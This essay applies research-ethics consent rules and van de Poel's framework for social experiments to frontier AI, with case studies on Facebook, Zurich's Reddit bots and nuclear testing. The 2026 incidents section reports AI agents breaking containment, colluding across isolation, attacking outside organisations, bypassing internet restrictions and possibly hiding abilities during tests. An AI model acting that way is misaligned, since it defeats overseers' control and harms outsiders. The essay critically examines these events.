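Internet companies can experiment on far more people than hospitals can. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, describe the most notorious case. Between 11 and 18 January 2012, Facebook hid some of the posts containing positive or negative words from the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether their friends' emotions were contagious. The researchers found a very small effect. None of the users knew about the experiment until the company and its academic partners published it in 2014.

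The researchers replied that they had hidden only a small share of posts, that users could still find those posts on their friends' pages, and that Facebook filters everyone's feed anyway. Others argued that users had consented by accepting the terms of service. But Forbes reported that Facebook did not add research to the listed uses of people's data until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data itself.

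A committee might have waived consent on the ground that hiding a few posts posed minimal risk. But some of the nearly 700,000 participants were probably severely depressed, and nobody checked on them. Facebook also did not tell users about the experiment afterwards, a step that Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of the study, later proposed for such experiments. Companies and academics still tend not to tell participants. *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention telling participants anything afterwards.

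From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The bots posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. They falsely stated in their instructions to the model that the users had given informed consent.

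The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in April. The researchers argued that they had to deceive people to find out how persuasive AI could be in real debates, and said that a person had checked every comment. In a draft of their results, they claimed that the bots changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. The university's ethics committee had advised them to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

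US research rules did not govern this Swiss study, but it would have had difficulty meeting them. A woman who confides in a supposed rape survivor may suffer real distress when she learns she was talking to a program. The researchers had a better case that seeking consent was impracticable, since people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. But the legal scholar James Grimmelmann said of the Facebook study that if this were enough to set consent aside, "informed consent would never be viable".

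### AI deployment against the five tests

Ethics committees do not review frontier model releases under these rules, but the five tests can show how far a release falls short of what a committee could approve. The table treats everyone on Earth as a participant and assumes that developers impose a serious risk of catastrophe.

| Test for a waiver | Could a release pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | No | A serious chance of extinction is far more dangerous than daily life |
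| Impracticable without the waiver | Yes | Nobody can collect 8 billion signatures |
| Identifiable data needed | Not relevant to the catastrophe | The danger comes from the model's abilities, not from personal records |
| No harm to rights or welfare | No | It endangers people's lives, including those who have publicly refused |
| Later information where appropriate | Partly | Developers can report on a safe release or a small accident, but not to anyone after an extinction |

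The minimal-risk test is decisive because most of the other tests offer little protection without it. If risk had no limit, the impracticability test would let a researcher strengthen her case for a waiver by endangering more people, since it is harder to ask 8 billion people for consent than to ask 80. Whether exposure harms people's rights and welfare also depends largely on the size of the danger. A release that added no more risk than a trip to the shops would arguably leave both intact.

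A developer who wants a waiver therefore has to argue that the risk is minimal. A release would clearly fail that test on Evan Hubinger's estimate, which puts the yearly risk of extinction at 500 or more times an American child's risk of dying on the roads. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction could accept the same rule about consent and still say that a release passes, because they would put the risk far below that of driving.

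Under the research rules, however, an ethics committee would judge the facts, rather than the developer. A US committee has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution, and members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review except to provide information. At present, developers mostly rate the catastrophic risk of their own models, sometimes with outside reviewers whose advice they can ignore.

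Developers could also try to raise the level of risk that counts as part of daily life. If five companies each impose a 0.2% annual risk of extinction, any one of them can say that people already live with a 0.8% risk from its rivals, so its own 0.2% is not unusual. If all five make this argument, a 1% annual risk becomes an ordinary part of life. A committee could avoid this by comparing each company's risk with the risks people faced before any of the five began.

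The minimal-risk test, like any rule based only on each person's risk, does not account for how many people are in danger. The rules were written with studies of hundreds or thousands of participants in mind. A committee reviewing global technologies would also need a limit on total harm.

The emergency exception would not help developers either, because most adults are able to give or refuse consent. A healthy thirty-year-old woman is also not in a life-threatening situation in the rule's sense, even if ageing will eventually kill her, and no animal study could show that superintelligence is likely to benefit her.

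### Why a product launch is not legally research

The US rules do not apply to most AI releases. They cover research that the federal government funds, conducts or regulates for this purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that releases a chatbot to earn money is usually not doing research in this sense, even if it learns a lot from its users.

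Even if a release counted as research, the rules would not cover most of the people at risk. They define a "human subject" as a living person about whom an investigator obtains data through contact, or whose identifiable information or tissue the investigator uses. A farmer in Malawi who has never been online would not be a subject, although the model might kill her. Review committees are also instructed not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. They could consider the risk of a model escaping during a test, but not the risk of a rival using the published results to build a more dangerous one.

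It is reasonable to treat research and practice differently, because a doctor treating a patient is trying to help her, while a researcher may be tempted to use her to gain knowledge. The Belmont Report reserves the word "practice" for interventions designed solely to help an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It adds that a new or untested procedure does not become research merely because people call it experimental.

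The distinction between research and treatment is not enough to justify AI developers exposing bystanders to risk without consent. We trust doctors because they treat their patients solely for the patients' good, but a bystander is not the developer's client, and the developer does not release a model solely for her good. Doctors also need consent for ordinary treatment. A surgeon who proves that an operation was not research avoids ethics committee review, but he still commits battery if his patient never agreed to the operation.

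The commission also wanted doctors to test radically new procedures in formal research at an early stage, so that these procedures would get more scrutiny. It left policy on social experiments to a later body because their problems might differ substantially from those of medicine.

Whether the law classes an activity as research makes little difference to the people it puts at risk. Suppose two factories release the same poisonous gas over the same town, one to study its effects and the other to save money on filters. The residents have as strong a complaint against the factory saving money as against the one doing research, whose researchers might warn someone if people fell ill.

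### Whether research rules are too strict

Many doctors and social scientists would reply that research ethics is a poor model for anything, because it stops harmless and useful work. For example, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues asked more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan to use a short checklist for inserting catheters, which included washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project was research and had not had a proper ethics review, and the data collection stopped. The officials relented a few months later, after a public outcry, and said the study would probably have qualified for a waiver.

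Any of those hospitals could have introduced the checklist without asking patients, as long as nobody studied the results. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in public opinion. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019, people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they did not object to imposing either one on everyone. On this view, Facebook's critics should have worried more about the filter it applies to everyone every day than about a week-long test.

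The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic utilitarian objection to requiring consent. A drug might help a great many people, yet nobody may be altruistic enough to volunteer for the risky study that would prove it works. Insisting on consent would then let people die whom the drug could have saved. The article also notes that recent reforms may have made consent requirements less demanding, especially in research.

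These are good reasons to relax the rules for studies of checklists and news feeds, where the danger is small, but weak reasons to relax them for a serious risk of death. The utilitarian objection does apply to serious risks, but if it succeeded, it would also justify conscripting healthy people into dangerous drug trials, which few critics of the rules would accept.

Defenders of ordinary innovation can make their case without discussing research. A committee that had to approve the first bicycles, microwave ovens and smartphones might have stopped some of them. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

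Thierer's default therefore has an exception for serious harm, and it differs from research ethics mainly in who has the burden of proof. A medical researcher has to show a committee that her study is safe enough before it starts, whereas an inventor may go ahead until someone shows that his product is dangerous. But nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, so critics would have to prove the danger beforehand, using evidence that is mostly held by the developer.

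## New technology as an experiment on society

Some writers on engineering ethics regard product launches as experiments, although the law does not treat most of them as research. These writers call the introduction of a technology a social experiment if there is no other way to learn its effects on society. For example, no laboratory could have shown how smartphones would affect family meals. If a launch is an experiment on the public, the public may have a claim to some of the protection that research volunteers receive.

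### Engineers as experimenters

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger compared engineering with medical research in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). *Entering the Social Experiment* (Fisher and Lightner, 2009) quotes a later edition, which likens engineering to drug testing because "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". Martin and Schinzinger wanted engineers to warn the public about side effects, as a responsible doctor warns a patient, and to respect people's right to decide whether to take part.

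They recognised that engineers often cannot identify everyone a project will affect. In those cases they would accept consent by proxy, on two conditions. Engineers must have spread the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. A group must then consent on behalf of many people who share its interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. For example, a residents' association might agree to a chemical plant on behalf of 400 similar households nearby.

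Such a group would be hard to find for AI, because everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction and people's interests differ widely. A panel of cancer patients could not represent healthy teenagers, and neither group could represent a farmer who expects to gain nothing.

Fisher and Lightner point out another weakness in the comparison with medicine. Doctors have studied the body a drug acts on, but engineers have no similar training in how societies work. They add that graduate students in engineering laboratories have a right to know about the possible social consequences of their research, because these students take part in the experiment too. The same could be true of staff at AI companies. TheWrap quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

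### Society as a laboratory

Scientists have unusual freedom to make mistakes. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that this freedom depends on keeping the effects of an experiment inside the laboratory, or at least making them reversible, interruptible or too small to matter. When scientists can test a technology only by using it in the world, society bears the consequences of their errors.

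Nuclear safety is one of their examples. Engineers build theories of how accidents happen to help prevent them, but only accidents can fully test those theories. In 1975 someone using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A major safety study the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could cause a major accident. When regulators tested electrical safety systems with such a fire in mind, they found unexpected faults in almost all American reactors.

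People can also run an experiment without paying attention to the results. In 1957 the German company Boehringer warned other manufacturers that their weedkillers could contain dioxin, a powerful poison, and told them how to reduce it. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Production by the old method grew, and American forces later sprayed contaminated weedkiller over Vietnam. Critics complained that Dow had done no research on long-term exposure, but Krohn and Weyer reply that "the exposure was the research process".

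Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a new technology into society is a genuine experiment. A scientist normally stands outside the system she studies, sets its conditions and decides when to stop. The engineers, regulators and customers of an electricity network are all part of it and pursue their own aims, so nobody controls it from outside. An attempt to stop the experiment may also fail or leave permanent changes. Kroes therefore urges caution in applying informed consent, a rule made for controlled experiments, to new technologies.

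Frontier AI fits his description well, since several companies and governments influence its development but none controls it. But this lack of control hardly weakens the case for protecting people. It gives them more reason to want a say beforehand, as a patient would if the surgeon could not stop the operation once it started.

### How van de Poel replaces informed consent

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is. By this definition, a frontier model with abilities that no earlier model had is experimental.

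In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling such technologies. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. One response is to try harder to predict the effects. Van de Poel instead favors introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting mistakes, an approach he traces partly to the philosopher Karl Popper.

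He rejects informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Like Hansson, he objects that engineers cannot identify everyone affected and that requiring consent would give each person a veto. He also finds Martin and Schinzinger's proxy groups unclear. Requiring a group to be unanimous may be too strict, but it is doubtful that a majority vote would still amount to informed consent. He adds that the information people would need may not exist. This objection is weaker than the others, since volunteers in early drug trials can validly accept unknown risks.

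Van de Poel therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. To see what they require in practice, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki and the main US criteria for approving research on people. He labelled each article with the principle or principles behind it. Nearly all the articles fitted the four principles, although two also needed a label for responsibility. He then grouped similar rules and rewrote them as 16 conditions for technology.

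Van de Poel weakened some of the rules when he adapted them to new technology. The Nuremberg Code forbids most experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, but van de Poel asks only that people contain and limit the harm, because unknown harm is always possible with a new technology. He also drops the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because it may be impossible to estimate either, and asks only that people can reasonably expect some benefit. A project can therefore meet his condition on benefits even if the expected harm is greater, which is a serious gap when the harm could be extinction.

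The table gives the conditions in shortened form, with a rough score for frontier AI in 2026.

| Principle | Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Other reasonable ways of learning about the risks come first | Partly: developers test models before release, but they are in a race |
| | 2. Someone monitors the risks and protects privacy | Partly: Anthropic took 11 months to notice that some weapons filters were off |
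| | 3. Those in charge can and will change or stop the experiment | Partly: companies have paused some work |
| | 4. They contain the risks as far as reasonably possible | No: models have broken out of tests |
| | 5. They scale up deliberately | Partly: some models go to selected customers first |
| | 6. They stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Doubtful: companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI |
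| | 7. The experiment does not weaken society's resilience | Unclear: people may lose skills they would need if AI failed |
| Doing good | 8. Social benefits are a reasonable expectation | Yes |
| | 9. Responsibilities are clear | Partly: developers have legal duties, but nobody is responsible for the race as a whole |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The subjects have information | No, for most bystanders |
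| | 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve | Partly: the EU has authorised ordinary products, but no legislature has accepted a stated risk of extinction |
| | 12. The subjects can influence the experiment | Barely |
| | 13. The subjects can withdraw | No, for a global risk |
| Acting justly | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit especially | No: children face the same risk of extinction as adults |
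| | 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | No: owners gain far more than most of those at risk |
| | 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, victims receive compensation | Not after extinction |

Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and he expects people to revise the list as they learn from using it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) asks whether some conditions are essential and doubts that the digital industry would accept any such framework without a large political and cultural change.

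### Information, approval, influence and withdrawal

Conditions 10 to 13 serve most of the purposes that consent serves in medicine. If a city were considering a trial of driverless taxis, for example, residents would first have to hear about the trial and its dangers, including the possibility of unknown ones. Their elected council would then vote on it. Residents could also help design, monitor and evaluate the trial, perhaps by keeping the taxis away from schools, and would have a say in ending it.

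Withdrawal from the trial is harder to arrange. A resident can refuse to ride in the taxis but still has to cross the road in front of them. The council could keep the taxis out of one district so that people who wanted to avoid the trial could live there, but few would move house for that reason.

Van de Poel calls democratic approval a form of collective consent, and worries that majorities could use it to sacrifice individuals for the common good. To prevent this, he relies on people being able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and on his conditions on justice. Approval also has to be renewed. *The ethics of nuclear power* (Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel, 2012) describes nuclear energy as a continuing experiment whose acceptability people must keep reassessing. A parliament that approved AI models in 2024 has therefore not settled whether the much more capable models of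 2026 are acceptable.

For a global risk, the right to withdraw brings back the veto that van de Poel wanted to avoid, since developers could respect one person's withdrawal only by ending the experiment. *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste*, a presentation that treats Sweden's waste store as a social experiment, lists information, democratic approval and influence as the minimum for collective risks and leaves out withdrawal. This omission makes the rule workable but removes the strongest protection for people who lose the vote.

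### Gradual release as a way to learn

AI developers defend gradual release with an argument much like van de Poel's. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, while watching for misuse. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand and adapt to AI, and that developers learn from real use. It also said it might change this policy if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

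Developing a technology in secret could well be worse than releasing it gradually. If a company worked in secret for ten years and then released a system far beyond anything people had seen, nobody would have practised dealing with smaller failures. Gradual release also gives governments a chance to regulate while the technology is still fairly easy to change.

Developers need time to learn from one step before taking the next. Anthropic released at least three models between late July and late September 2026. It had taken four months to disclose that its weapons filters had failed. With a similar delay, the public might not hear about a fault in one model until several newer ones were in use. Medicine also limits who may use a new product and for what. Asveld notes that many drugs are available only on prescription, for a particular need, while most new technologies enter society without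 such controls.

Restricting an AI model to a small group of customers limits how many criminals can misuse it, but does little to contain a model that can act by itself. The danger then comes from what the model can do, and it can cause harm during testing even if it has no customers.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A column in TheWrap describes them as breaking out of their containment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them.

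Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's model completed attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the result does not show how often the public version would do this. It still suggests that containment is becoming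 more important as models improve.

The simulation let the institute learn about the danger without harming a real company, which is how van de Poel's conditions are meant to work. In the Hugging Face case, the effects spread outside what was supposed to be a laboratory. By Krohn and Weyer's standard, a developer whose tests can harm outsiders can no longer claim a scientist's freedom to make mistakes, even if it never releases the model. Requiring democratic approval only for releases would therefore be too late, because the public experiment can begin during training or testing.

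In the developers' defence, nobody appears to have died in these incidents, and the companies disclosed them. People who favour trial and error can reasonably say that these were the kind of small failures they hoped to learn from.

### Who can stop the experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks, although in February it had dropped its general pledge to pause.

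OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pausing sets a developer back against its competitors, so pauses like these are evidence that developers are willing to stop.

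They are weaker evidence that developers are able to stop in time. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, which was too late to stop it. Kroes gives the Chernobyl disaster, which began with a safety test, as an example of an experiment that escaped the control of the people running it.

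Each company also decided for itself when to pause and resume, while its rivals remained free to continue. In emergency medical trials, by contrast, an independent committee monitors the data. TheWrap mentions a bill by Congressman Ted Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models. This ability would help with a model running on the company's own computers, but not with copies that had escaped.

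### Errors nobody survives

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors. 4TU.Ethics' *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, the page for van de Poel's research project, says the project concerns technologies with "potentially catastrophic hazards", including nuclear power and biotechnology. After most nuclear accidents, survivors can investigate what went wrong and redesign the reactors, but no one could do this after human extinction.

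A record of safe releases is also poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose developers release 100 models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release had carried an independent 3% risk, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no catastrophe (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The record therefore barely rules out a 3% risk per release, which is far more than most people would accept. To rule out a one-in-a-million risk with the same confidence, developers would need about 3 million safe releases of equally dangerous models.

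People can sometimes learn about a catastrophe from a smaller event. Krohn and Weyer describe how scientists tested the theory of nuclear winter, which predicts that smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth after a nuclear war. In 1987 lightning set fire to about 200 square kilometres of forest near the border between California and Oregon. Temperatures under the smoke were about 20°C lower than in unaffected areas, which supported the theory.

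Developers might likewise learn from simulated attacks and minor incidents. That would work only if smaller failures came before a fatal one and had similar causes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, as quoted by TheWrap, considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. If he is right, developers may learn little about such a superintelligence from today's models. The problem is worse if, as Häggström warns may happen, a clever model hides its abilities during tests.

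Van de Poel gives a reason to be careful with such arguments. He thinks that scenarios which are "morally thrilling but very unlikely" draw attention away from more important problems. In the 1980s, for example, Eric Drexler imagined tiny robots that would copy themselves until they had consumed all the matter on the planet, leaving only "grey goo", but he later conceded that this was not very likely.

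His warning applies to AI if extinction is about as unlikely as grey goo. But several researchers who build the technology consider extinction a serious possibility, and a risk above 10% would not be a distraction. The warning is still useful for setting priorities, because a government that planned only for a hostile superintelligence might neglect hacking by today's agents, which has already happened. Better containment and monitoring would help with both.

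### Whether the conditions make consent unnecessary

If the city's taxi trial met all the conditions, the city probably would not need each pedestrian's consent. A pedestrian would know about the trial, have some influence over it and benefit from safer streets. If a taxi broke her leg, she would receive compensation. She might still dislike the taxis, but her lack of consent does not seem to give her any further claim.

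Sometimes, though, a person should have had the chance to agree, and whoever acted without asking her has only an excuse. Suppose a man cannot reach his neighbour and takes her car to drive a dying child to hospital. He acts rightly, but he still owes her an explanation and the cost of any damage.

For a risk of extinction, the conditions could provide at most an excuse of this kind. Even a developer who met all the others could not let people withdraw, reverse the harm or compensate the victims, which are the protections that matter most to someone who was outvoted. Van de Poel allows strong moral reasons to override his conditions, so a developer might still be justified in going ahead if waiting were even more dangerous. But that justification would rest on the danger of waiting, and the people who had refused would still not have consented.

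Developers who want to rely on that excuse would first have to meet the conditions that are within their power. They could secure their tests, inform the public more fully and give an outside body the authority to halt training, none of which requires individual consent from 8 billion people.

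## Nuclear testing and other exposures without consent

Nuclear testing is the best-documented case of experts exposing other people to the dangers of a new technology without asking them. On a few occasions, scientists also had to consider whether an experiment might kill everyone. The records show how the experts judged the risks, what they told the people who would bear them, and what those people got when they complained.

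### Whether the first bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who checked the idea at the time and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

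Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot air loses as radiation, since the reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the more dangerous assumption. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their main finding, that the losses were always greater. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures. A bomb could reach them only by heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the first bomb.

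Even so, the three physicists ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström cites this sentence as evidence that the people in charge of Trinity, the first nuclear test, went ahead without knowing that it was safe. But the test took place in July 1945, more than a year before the date on the report. The sentence shows at most that any calculations available in 1945 would also have benefited from more work.

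Compton's view is disputed. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that, in Buck's account, Compton would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives a figure nine times smaller, one in three million. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and in 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Kent agrees that the 1946 report contains no such probability, but finds it odd that Compton never corrected Buck.

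If Buck was right, one official chose the risk of extinction that everyone else would bear. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton's limit would have been several thousand times stricter than the 2% risk that Scott Aaronson accepts for AI. The comparison with Nazi rule no longer applied by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

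Bethe insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable, and physicists now agree. There is a good case that he owed nobody an explanation, since nobody was ever in danger and he was certain of it. He told Horgan that the thought of ignition never occurred to him at the test. The same defence would not excuse a scientist who believed there was a real chance of disaster, just as a man who fires a gun at a stranger, thinking it may be loaded, acts badly even if it turns out to be empty.

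According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, few people knew of the scientists' fears before Buck's article, and the 1946 report stayed classified until 1973. In a March 1946 article, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020, Bethe assured readers that nobody could explode the air or the sea. He argued that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be rarer than those inside stars, where they are already extremely slow.

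### The people downwind of Trinity

Trinity harmed people through fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters. The scientists had trouble predicting even the size of the explosion. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about one kiloton, decided that he was "very safe" five miles away, and stood on an earthen mound to watch. The yield was 18.6 kilotons, and a more recent estimate puts it near 25. Unlike the people harmed by the fallout, Kistiakowsky had chosen where to stand.

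Thousands of people lived within 50 miles of the Trinity test site in New Mexico's desert, and nobody warned them. The army had prepared to evacuate them but did not, and told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Ash fell on ranches and into the cisterns families drank from. Five days later Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, reported that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a strip about 90 miles long. He recommended that future tests take place at least 150 miles from any population.

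The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that fallout from the Trinity test had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. The estimate is uncertain, partly because nobody took enough measurements in 1945. Wartime secrecy prevented the army from telling the ranchers about the bomb, but the army could still have moved them away for a few weeks under a false pretext, since it was willing to lie to them afterwards.

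### What the people of Bikini agreed to

The United States held its next tests in the Marshall Islands, which it had captured from Japan in 1944. The UN human rights office describes the relocation of Bikini Atoll's people in *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). On 24 January 1946 the American government declared the atoll its "final choice" for a test site. In February the islands' military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked the Bikinians to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". Their leader, Juda, said they would go, and in March the navy took 167 people to Rongerik Atoll, where they soon ran short of food.

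The table judges their agreement by the usual conditions for valid consent.

| Condition | Did the agreement of 1946 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Competence | Yes: the adults could decide for themselves |
| Information | No: the Americans described the move as temporary and did not explain that the atoll might become uninhabitable |
| Understanding | Doubtful: nobody on Bikini had seen a nuclear weapon or its effects |
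| Voluntariness | No: the navy controlled the islands, and Washington had already chosen the site |
| An act of agreement | Yes: Juda gave an answer on the community's behalf |

People can consent to unknown risks only if someone tells them that the risks are unknown. Even if nobody knew in 1946 how long the contamination would last, the Americans knew enough to warn the islanders of that uncertainty, since Warren, who ran radiation safety at Bikini, had reported on the dust from Trinity. Asking for consent after the decision would also fail the modern rule that an Indigenous people must consent before a project starts.

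Even a valid agreement would not have covered what happened later. The Bikinians agreed to leave for a while. The United States exploded two bombs at the atoll that summer and eventually carried out 23 tests there. In 1968 it announced that the atoll was habitable again, and some families returned. Ten years later it moved them out because radioactive caesium was building up in their bodies.

### Castle Bravo and Project 4.1

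On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. The wind carried the fallout to inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, whose people had not agreed to the test or to being exposed. Children there played in the white ash.

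The Americans took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrōk. They knew that the people of Ailuk would receive more radiation than the permitted limit, but never evacuated them because they thought the effort too great for the health risk. A reassessment by Kohn (1988) put the dose on Rongelap at 190 rem in two days, which is 1,900 times the international safety standard for the public of 0.1 rem a year. Many of the islanders later developed thyroid disease, and some developed thyroid cancer.

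Within days American doctors began Project 4.1, which both treated and studied the victims. Its final report was *Study of Response of Human Beings Accidentally Exposed to Significant Fallout Radiation*, by Cronkite, Bond and colleagues. Some Marshallese suspect that the exposure was deliberate. The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which in the 1990s investigated Cold War research, found no evidence of that, but it concluded that consent for the tests and treatment "appears to have been neither sought nor obtained".

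Victims of an accident still have the right to refuse to become research subjects. The doctors who treated people exposed to fallout had an interest in studying them as well as curing them. Conard, Cronkite and colleagues wrote in *Fallout Radiation* that their findings on 290 exposed people had influenced medicine and civil defence planning. American officials declared Rongelap perfectly safe when they sent its islanders home in 1957, and noted that the return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The islanders left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe.

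In May 1954 the Marshallese petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised American rule over the islands, to stop the tests or, if that was impossible, to insist on every precaution. The United States exploded another bomb the following week. It told the council that it had no safer test site under its jurisdiction and that the exposed people had recovered, and the council let it continue. After a second petition in 1956, the United States carried out 49 more tests.

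The United States was legally the islanders' trustee and had a duty to protect their health. A proxy may sometimes accept a risk for people in its care, but the United States had a strong interest in the tests, and the islanders could speak for themselves. Some officials also valued the islanders' lives less than their own. Merril Eisenbud, who had directed health and safety at the Atomic Energy Commission, reportedly said in 1956 that the Marshallese did not live like civilised people but were "more like us than mice".

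### Fallout that reached everyone

The largest explosions threw fallout so high that winds spread it around the world. American scientists had considered this possibility early. The classified report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the whole planet's air.

The global average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, about a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources. If risk is proportional to dose, at roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts gives each person a one-in-200,000 chance of dying from it. Among the 3.2 billion people then alive, one year's exposure would cause about 16,000 deaths. Some scientists doubt that such small doses are dangerous. But if the proportional rule is right, governments that told citizens their individual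 risk was tiny were correct, even though the tests caused thousands of deaths.

After Kodak complained that fallout was fogging its film, the Atomic Energy Commission gave film manufacturers advance information about where fallout from Nevada tests might land. It did not give the same information to parents whose children drank milk from cows grazing in those areas. The milk contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in the United States.

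Citizens found out some of the facts for themselves. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth, and eventually collected about 320,000. Teeth absorb strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, much as they absorb calcium. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. Parents could see that the tests were affecting their own families, and the survey added to public pressure for a ban.

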